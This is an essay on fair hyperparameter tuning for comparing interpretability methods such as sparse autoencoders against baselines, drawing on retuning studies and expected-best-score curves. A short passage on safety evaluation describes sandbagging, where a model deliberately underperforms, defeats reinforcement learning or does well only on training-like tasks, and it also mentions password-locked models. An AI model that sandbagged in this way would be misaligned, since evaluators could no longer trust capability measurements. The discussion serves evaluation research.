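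By 2024, according to Greenblatt and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all planned to use fine-tuning in their evaluations. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. In Greenblatt and colleagues' own experiments, fine-tuning on weak demonstrations often left a model performing far below its actual ability, so finding no dangerous knowledge in such a test is weaker evidence that the model has none.

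### Bounds and rankings

A safety evaluator wants to know whether a model's ceiling is below some level of danger $D$. Since the ceiling is the score plus the shortfall, the evaluator needs an upper limit $m$ on the shortfall, and can call the model safe if

$$S + m < D.$$

A comparison of methods contains a similar problem. Method A's ceiling can't be lower than its score, so A certainly has the higher ceiling if

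$$S_A > S_B + m_B,$$

where $m_B$ is an upper limit on the loser's shortfall. Somebody who wants to prove that B is worse therefore has the same task as a safety evaluator, and needs to look hard for B's best performance. How well A was tuned doesn't matter for this purpose.

The analogy fails when nobody can put a useful limit on the shortfall, which is usually the case. Readers then have to hope that the two shortfalls are similar. The invented methods from the first section, A and B, have ceilings of 0.80 and 0.74. If both fall short by 0.12, they score 0.68 and 0.62, and the ranking is right. If somebody then reduces only B's shortfall, to 0.02, B scores 0.72 and the ranking becomes wrong, even though B's score is more accurate. In a safety evaluation, the same work on B would be useful regardless of what anyone did with A.

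A safety evaluator will accept some overestimates of a model's capabilities, because missing a dangerous one can lead a developer to release the model with too few safeguards. In a comparison of methods, overestimating one method is as bad as underestimating the other. Elicitation guidance that asks for as much effort as possible therefore suits safety evaluation, but a comparison also needs equal effort on each method.

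Safety evaluators, unlike users of SAEs, have to consider that a model might underperform deliberately. Taylor and colleagues describe how it could either defeat reinforcement learning by never giving a good answer to reinforce, or do well only on tasks that look like training. An SAE's shortfalls come from the data, the code and the people using it, so an ordinary search over settings has a better chance of finding them.

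### Eliciting or teaching

Oak gained about 35 points from one demonstration but only 13 from the password. Either Oak learned something new from the demonstration, or the password didn't bring out its full ability. Taylor and colleagues can't tell from their experiment which explanation is right, and they warn that the larger gain could mislead people about how much ability Oak was hiding.

Tic-tac-toe is a clearer case of teaching. The opponent always plays the same way, so a model that has seen one winning game can win again by repeating the moves. Training on a single example took most of the models to nearly 100%, including those with no hidden capability. A large gain from very little data therefore doesn't prove that a model already had the capability.

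Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model takes from its training data. They begin by noting that a hidden capability and a missing one can produce identical scores before training. So they look at the course of training. Show the model labelled examples one at a time, and before each update record its loss $\ell_i$ on the next label, which is the number of bits needed to encode that label using the model's prediction. Then subtract the average loss $L_{\text{final}}$ of the finished model on new examples, and add up the differences:

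$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\ell_i - L_{\text{final}}\right).$$

In an invented example, two models start by guessing at yes-or-no questions, with a loss of one bit per label, and both end up answering perfectly. One gets everything right after ten examples, so its total loss is 10 bits. The other improves steadily over 10,000 examples, and its total loss is about 5,000 bits. The second model had far more to learn, although the two models' scores match both before and after training.

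The measure depends on the training algorithm, so a badly chosen learning rate could make a hidden capability look like one that had to be taught. Donoway and colleagues show with toy models that a single example can reveal a lot about an underlying rule, so a low total doesn't guarantee that the model knew the rule beforehand.

The type of training isn't enough to tell us whether a capability was elicited or created either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced itself, while reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its original state may only amplify what it already does. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, good demonstrations were the most reliable way to recover a capability, but demonstrations also have the most potential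 to teach a new one. Reinforcement learning reveals less of the answer, but in the experiments it failed when the model rarely found a correct answer by itself.

If anyone can download a model's weights, they can also fine-tune it, so a capability that one demonstration can teach is nearly as worrying as one the model already had. If people can only prompt the model, counting what fine-tuning taught it would overstate the danger. Greenblatt and colleagues leave fine-tuning out of their definition of possessing a capability, and say the definition therefore misses some of what people with access to the weights could exploit.

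The same question arises when researchers use labelled examples to choose SAE latents, since the labels may supply the concept that the dictionary was supposed to find. In the sandbagging game, the honest models showed how much a demonstration could raise a score when there was nothing hidden to recover. An untrained SAE, like the one whose score Klotz and colleagues subtract, could show how much the labels alone raise a score if researchers chose its latents by the same procedure.

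## How much tuning is fair

Equal tuning effort can mean the same number of trials, the same compute or the same hours of a researcher's time, and a method that wins under one of these rules may lose under another. Researchers in other areas of machine learning have argued about this for longer than interpretability researchers have, and several teams have retuned baselines that newer methods had beaten.

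### What retuning did to older results

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retuned the LSTM, an old language model design, and two newer designs that had beaten it in published results. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. After retuning, an LSTM with 24 million parameters reached 58.3 on a standard benchmark. One of the newer designs had a published score of 65.4 at the same size, and retuning improved it only to 62.2. Melis and colleagues think its inventors had already tuned it more than others had tuned the LSTM, something they call "nearly unavoidable" when developing a model.

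Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared seven kinds of generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of model that learns to produce images. They tried 100 random settings of each on every dataset and found no evidence that any design consistently outperformed one from the original GAN paper. However, the best Wasserstein GAN, a newer design, scored better than the best original one on all four datasets, though the difference on one was negligible.

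Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together. Papers in this field often claimed to improve on the contrastive loss, a method from 2006, by more than 100%. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, gave every method 50 rounds of automatic tuning. On a dataset of bird photographs, the contrastive loss then scored 68.1% and ArcFace, a 2019 method, scored 67.5%. On photographs of cars, ArcFace still led by almost four points. Some of the low baseline figures in earlier papers seem to come from a 2016 implementation that used only a small part of each batch. Later papers copied these figures instead of rerunning the baselines.

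An optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. Several papers had claimed that a new optimiser trained language models twice as fast as AdamW, the standard one. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) made AdamW up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate in a recipe many of those papers had used. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were at most 1.4 times as fast, and only about 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion parameters.

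Poor tuning can also be mistaken for a limit on what a method can do. An earlier paper had claimed that the LAMB optimiser outperforms Adam, the older optimiser that AdamW is based on, once each training step uses 16,384 examples or more. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) retuned Adam and got a lower loss than LAMB with 32,768 examples per step (1.277 compared with 1.342).

These studies make it hard to trust a large published lead over a baseline that nobody has tuned recently. They don't show how often retuning changes a result, though, because a retuning that confirmed the old ranking would make a less interesting paper.

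### Six candidate rules

Running every method with its default settings takes the least work and leaves the researcher little room to favour one method. This is sensible when most users will also keep the defaults, as many people who download an SAE do. However, defaults tend to improve with years of use, so an old method may have excellent defaults while a new method's are little more than guesses. Lucic and colleagues point out that the research community had already tuned several popular GANs. A familiar default can also be poor. For example, the learning rate that slowed AdamW came from the GPT-3 recipe.

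Identical settings suit a comparison of two versions of one method that differ in a single part. But Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimiser and 0.1 for AdamW. The frozen-SAE study used identical learning rates, which could hide a similar difference. *LSTM* (2015) compared a standard LSTM with eight variants that each changed exactly one thing, the ideal case for identical settings, and still tuned every variant separately.

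Task conditions should be the same for every method. One widely cited metric-learning paper used a stronger pretrained network than competing methods had used. Before any further training, that network scored 48.7% on the bird photographs, against 41.1% for the network used by the competing methods. In a comparison involving SAEs, every method should get the same model, labelled examples and choice of layers.

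The rule that every method gets the same number of trials is easy to state and check. It works well if the methods have similar numbers of settings and a trial takes about the same amount of compute for each. Ten trials are enough to find a decent learning rate, but trying every combination of five values for each of six settings takes 15,625. (Melis and colleagues print "nearly 8000", apparently because they swapped the five and the six.) Lucic and colleagues acknowledge that the rule favours methods with few settings, but they accept this because practitioners face the same difficulty when they search for settings.

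The search ranges matter as much as the number of trials, since a range centred on good values needs fewer trials. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) therefore treats the ranges as part of the optimiser. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) suggests that Adam with only its learning rate tuned could count as a different optimiser from Adam with every setting tuned. By the same reasoning, an SAE with a fixed layer is a different method from an SAE whose user can choose the layer.

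Giving each method equal compute is fairer when one method's trials need much more of it, and it matches the situation of somebody with a fixed number of GPU-hours. But it can leave the method with the longer trials almost untuned. The 60 GPU-hours it takes to train five of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs are enough to train 3,600 probes at a minute each.

The hardware can affect the ranking too. Wen and colleagues found the optimiser Muon faster than the optimiser Mars, while Semenov and colleagues, in another large study, found the opposite. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text in each training step. Their chips ran efficiently only with batches above 400,000 tokens, whereas Semenov and colleagues had fewer chips and did most of their tuning with batches of 100,000 tokens or less. Each ranking may be right for people with equipment like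 that used in the study.

Some methods depend more on human effort than on compute, because someone has to write a prompt, read descriptions of latents or clean a dataset. For these, it makes sense to give each method the same number of hours. But hours are hard to measure and people differ in skill. Someone who has trained SAEs for two years brings that experience to a one-day test. *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) calls manual search the least reproducible way to find settings, because different people make different decisions. An AI agent with a fixed token allowance would be easier to standardise, though it may know one method better than another from its training data.

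The remaining rule is to let each method's advocates tune it as well as they can. This gets closest to each method's best possible performance, since advocates know their method's quirks and want it to win. But the result may depend on which side has more money and patience. The test must also be one that neither side has seen, or both will tune to it. Advocates could submit their final settings to a neutral team, which would run them on new tasks.

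Researchers can combine these rules. *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018) simulated a practitioner who uses part of a fixed budget to try published good settings and the rest to search for new ones. This seems a good model for comparing SAEs with other methods. Each method's advocates would supply starting points and ranges, so that years of experience aren't wasted, and each method would then get the same compute for further search.

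### The winner can depend on the budget

None of these rules sets the size of the tuning budget. Suppose four random settings of method A score 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, and four of method B score 0.68, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72. A has the higher best score, but someone who could run only one trial would usually do better with B.

Dodge and colleagues propose reporting the expected best score after $n$ trials. Take the $N$ scores from a random search and sort them from lowest to highest, so that $v_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th. The chance that one random draw from this list is no higher than $v_{(i)}$ is $i/N$ (assuming no ties), and the chance that all $n$ draws are no higher is $(i/N)^n$. Subtracting the chance that all of them are lower than $v_{(i)}$ leaves the chance that the best draw is exactly $v_{(i)}$. The expected best score is therefore

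$$E_n = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right].$$

With four scores and two trials, the weights in brackets are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16. For method A this gives

$$E_2 = \frac{0.50 + 3(0.60) + 5(0.70) + 7(0.80)}{16} = 0.7125.$$

| Trials | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.703 |
| 2 | 0.713 | 0.711 |
| 4 | 0.762 | 0.716 |

Method B leads after one trial, the methods nearly tie after two, and method A leads clearly after four. A paper that reported only one of these rows could recommend either method, depending on which row it chose, so it should report the whole curve. This takes no extra experiments, because the search has already produced the scores.

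Dodge and colleagues found such a crossing on a real task, sorting film reviews into five levels of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than 10 trials, and a small neural network did better with more. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) notes that researchers with different budgets can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same two models.

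The formula assumes random search. It doesn't apply if a person or an algorithm chose each setting after seeing earlier scores, and Dodge and colleagues make no claim about budgets larger than the one used. It also gives low estimates when $n$ is close to $N$, because it draws scores with replacement. In the example, four draws miss A's best score 32% of the time, so the formula gives 0.762 although the best of the four actual trials was 0.80. Averaging the better score over all pairs of different trials would give 0.733 for A and 0.713 for B at $n = 2$, so the two would no longer be nearly tied. A longer search reduces the underestimate.

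Noise is a more serious problem for interpretability scores, because the formula treats a lucky score as if it came from a good setting. If all of A's settings were equally good and its scores varied only through evaluation noise, its true score would be about 0.65 at every budget, and B would always be better. Researchers should choose the best setting on one set of data and score it again on another before they plot the curve.

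### Training, labels, search and use

Methods compared under a single budget can differ greatly in how much they cost and who pays. Training an SAE is usually the largest cost. Training Gemma Scope took about $6.3 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. A chip comparable to Google's TPU v5e performs about $10^{14}$ operations a second at half its peak speed, so training would take 175,000 chip-hours. At \$1.20 to \$2.00 an hour, that would cost between \$210,000 and \$350,000. The estimate leaves out running Gemma itself and storing its activations, so the full cost was probably higher.

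Google paid this once, for more than 400 SAEs that anyone can download. Spread over the 113 datasets of the largest probing study, the midpoint of \$280,000 would be about \$2,500 per dataset. Over 10,000 tasks it would be \$28 each. If an SAE saves a user $s$ dollars per task compared with the best alternative, the number of tasks needed to recover the cost is

$$K = \frac{280{,}000}{s}.$$

At a saving of \$50 per task, it would take 5,600 tasks to recover the cost. If a linear probe costs less and works at least as well, the saving per task $s$ is zero or negative, and no amount of reuse recovers the cost. The argument from reuse is therefore weak for probing, where SAEs have shown no clear advantage. It is stronger for open-ended exploration, because a probe needs labels for a concept that somebody has already thought of.

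A dictionary is also specific to one model, so it stays useful only as long as people keep studying that model. Google has since released a separate collection for Gemma 3.

Training one SAE is affordable, but searching over designs and settings is expensive. If an A100 costs \$2 an hour, a 12-hour run costs \$24. Trying four designs with five sparsity levels, five learning rates and three seeds takes 300 runs, or \$7,200 for a single layer. Wen and colleagues reduced a similar cost by tuning small models, fitting a curve to how the best settings changed with model size and amount of data, and using it to predict the settings for larger models. In one check at 1.2 billion parameters, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best from a full search. Nobody has shown that the same approach works for SAEs of different widths, but it would be worth trying.

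Comparing methods by training tokens can exaggerate the difference in compute. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports that BeFOND matched Gemma Scope SAEs at probing after about 6 million tokens, and calls this a more than 1,000-fold reduction because Google trained those SAEs on 8 billion. But the SAEs may have reached that probing score with fewer tokens, since many metrics in the SAEBench experiments had made most of their gains by 50 million. BeFOND also refines its answer in several steps for each input, so each token may take more compute to process. Wen and colleagues also compare optimisers by tokens, but this is justified in their case because a good implementation keeps the extra work per step below 10%.

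Labeled data is a separate requirement from tuning. AxBench uses 144 labeled examples for each of 500 concepts, or 72,000 in total. An SAE trains without labels, but its users often need some to find the right latent.

Once someone has chosen the latent, using it may take very little computation. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, a latent's activation depends only on its own encoder weights and threshold, so computing one latent takes about as much work as running a linear probe. A TopK SAE has to compute all of its latents to find the largest. This difference would matter far more in a monitoring system that processes every message than to a researcher who looks at a few hundred texts.

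### Tuning on the task or on other tasks

A researcher can tune a method on labelled data from the task itself, or tune it on other tasks and reuse the settings. Melis and colleagues compared these options for an LSTM. When they tuned it on one collection of text and tested it on a second, its perplexity was 76.3. Tuning it on the second collection lowered this to 65.9. Earlier papers had routinely reused settings between these two collections.

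Tuning a method on the task gives a better estimate of the best it can do there. This is fair if a user would have the same labelled data, as someone building a spam filter would. It is misleading for a tool meant to find unknown concepts, because its user has no answers to tune against. Researchers testing such a tool should choose the settings on some concepts and test them on others. Methods may differ in how well their settings transfer. Lucic and colleagues found that good hyperparameter ranges for the original GAN carried over to new datasets, while the Wasserstein GAN was more sensitive to its hyperparameters, though it scored better when tuned on each dataset.

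Tuning on the test data is never fair, but Musgrave and colleagues found that most metric-learning papers had done it. These papers used no validation set and reported the highest test accuracy reached during training. The Quiver of Arrows design avoids this by choosing the method on validation data.

Labels used to choose an SAE latent count as tuning data too. Choosing one latent out of 16,384 can take at most 14 bits of information from them, since $2^{14} = 16{,}384$, whereas a probe on Gemma-2-2B fits 2,304 numbers. The SAE user is therefore less likely to overfit, but if the dictionary is good, those 14 bits may be enough to identify the concept. A fair comparison gives every method the same labels, as Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend when they ask for "matched information". Needing very few labels might turn out to be an SAE's main advantage, and a comparison can only show this if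 it counts them.

### When a critic may stop

A critic who tests somebody else's method can always try one more setting. Wen and colleagues used an explicit stopping rule:

1. Start from settings close to those in the paper that proposed the optimiser.
2. Vary one setting over a fixed list of values and leave the others alone.
3. Keep a new value if it lowers the validation loss by more than 0.003.
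4. Do the same for every other setting, then start again, and stop when no single change helps by that much.

In their worked example for AdamW, changing the warm-up length and the batch size lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. This rule can end tuning too early if two settings have to change together, as an SAE's L0 and the number of latents in a probe might. It also takes a lot of compute. Melis and colleagues ran an automatic tuner until it seemed to have converged, which took about 1,500 trials for one model, and few people could train that many SAEs.

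For SAE benchmarks, the threshold should depend on the noise in the score. One-latent probing scores had to differ by 0.035 in Chanin's audit, but have to differ by only 0.004 in the version with 113 datasets. With the noisier score, a critic might reject ten successive changes that each added 0.01, and stop 0.10 below the score the method can reach. A noisy benchmark can therefore cause critics to stop tuning too early, as well as allow methods to win by luck.

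The length of the search should also depend on the winning margin. A critic could reasonably stop after a moderate search when the lead is as large as prompting's on AxBench (0.73), but should search much longer when it is as small as difference-in-means' (0.07). If doubling the number of trials adds 0.01 on the expected-best curve and the method trails by 0.30, more trials of the same kind are unlikely to change the result.

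Critics could still miss a setting that nobody thought to vary, just as a search over GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort would have missed the effect of its harness. Before tuning a method, they can reduce this risk by asking its developers which settings matter. For optimisers, *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine kinds of setting to tune for a strong AdamW baseline, from the learning rate to numerical precision. A similar list for SAEs would help critics judge when they have tuned enough, and would make it harder for developers to add new requirements after their method loses a comparison.

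It also matters that researchers choose the stopping rule before they see the results. Suppose two methods are equally good, and a researcher compares them after each round of tuning and stops as soon as the preferred one is ahead. If each comparison is an independent coin toss, the preferred method has a 97% chance of getting ahead within five rounds.

### Who has to prove what

Critics can argue that the people who propose a method should have to show that it works. A simple baseline already works, and nobody can test every variant of the more complicated method. If each failure counts as a sign of bad tuning, no result can count against the method. Being hard to tune is also a disadvantage, because ordinary users will have the same trouble as the critic. Melis and colleagues want researchers to report when a method adds many new settings or works only within a narrow range of settings.

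Defenders of a new method can reply that one failed attempt doesn't show that the method can't work. The critic's baseline may have benefited from decades of other people's tuning, while the new method has had a few years. Defenders can add that a benchmark for probing or steering doesn't measure discovery, which is what many of them want SAEs for. If everyone abandons a method because of a weak test, the field could lose something useful, since nobody will be looking for better settings.

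Both sides are right about some claims, because different claims require different evidence. A critic needs only one honest experiment to say "this SAE, with these settings, lost to a linear probe". Saying "SAEs are worse than linear probes for this task" requires a serious search for settings that make the SAE perform well. "SAEs can't do this task" requires an argument about the method itself, because no search is long enough to establish it. A defender can refute that last claim with one good result, but recommending SAEs to other people requires comparing SAEs with tuned rivals, using only the resources those people would have.

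Once a critic has published the settings, the ranges and the code, it seems reasonable to ask the defender for a specific improvement. Defenders know their method, so they can find a better setting with less work than a critic would need to rule one out. Makelov and colleagues partly met this standard when they re-ran the indirect-object experiments. They produced SAEs that worked, but used the known answer to choose them. A defender could make a stronger reply by choosing settings without the test answers, staying within a stated budget and giving the baseline the same opportunity to improve. If the defender says only that better settings might exist, a practitioner has good reason to use the baseline for now, though a researcher can still think the method deserves more work.
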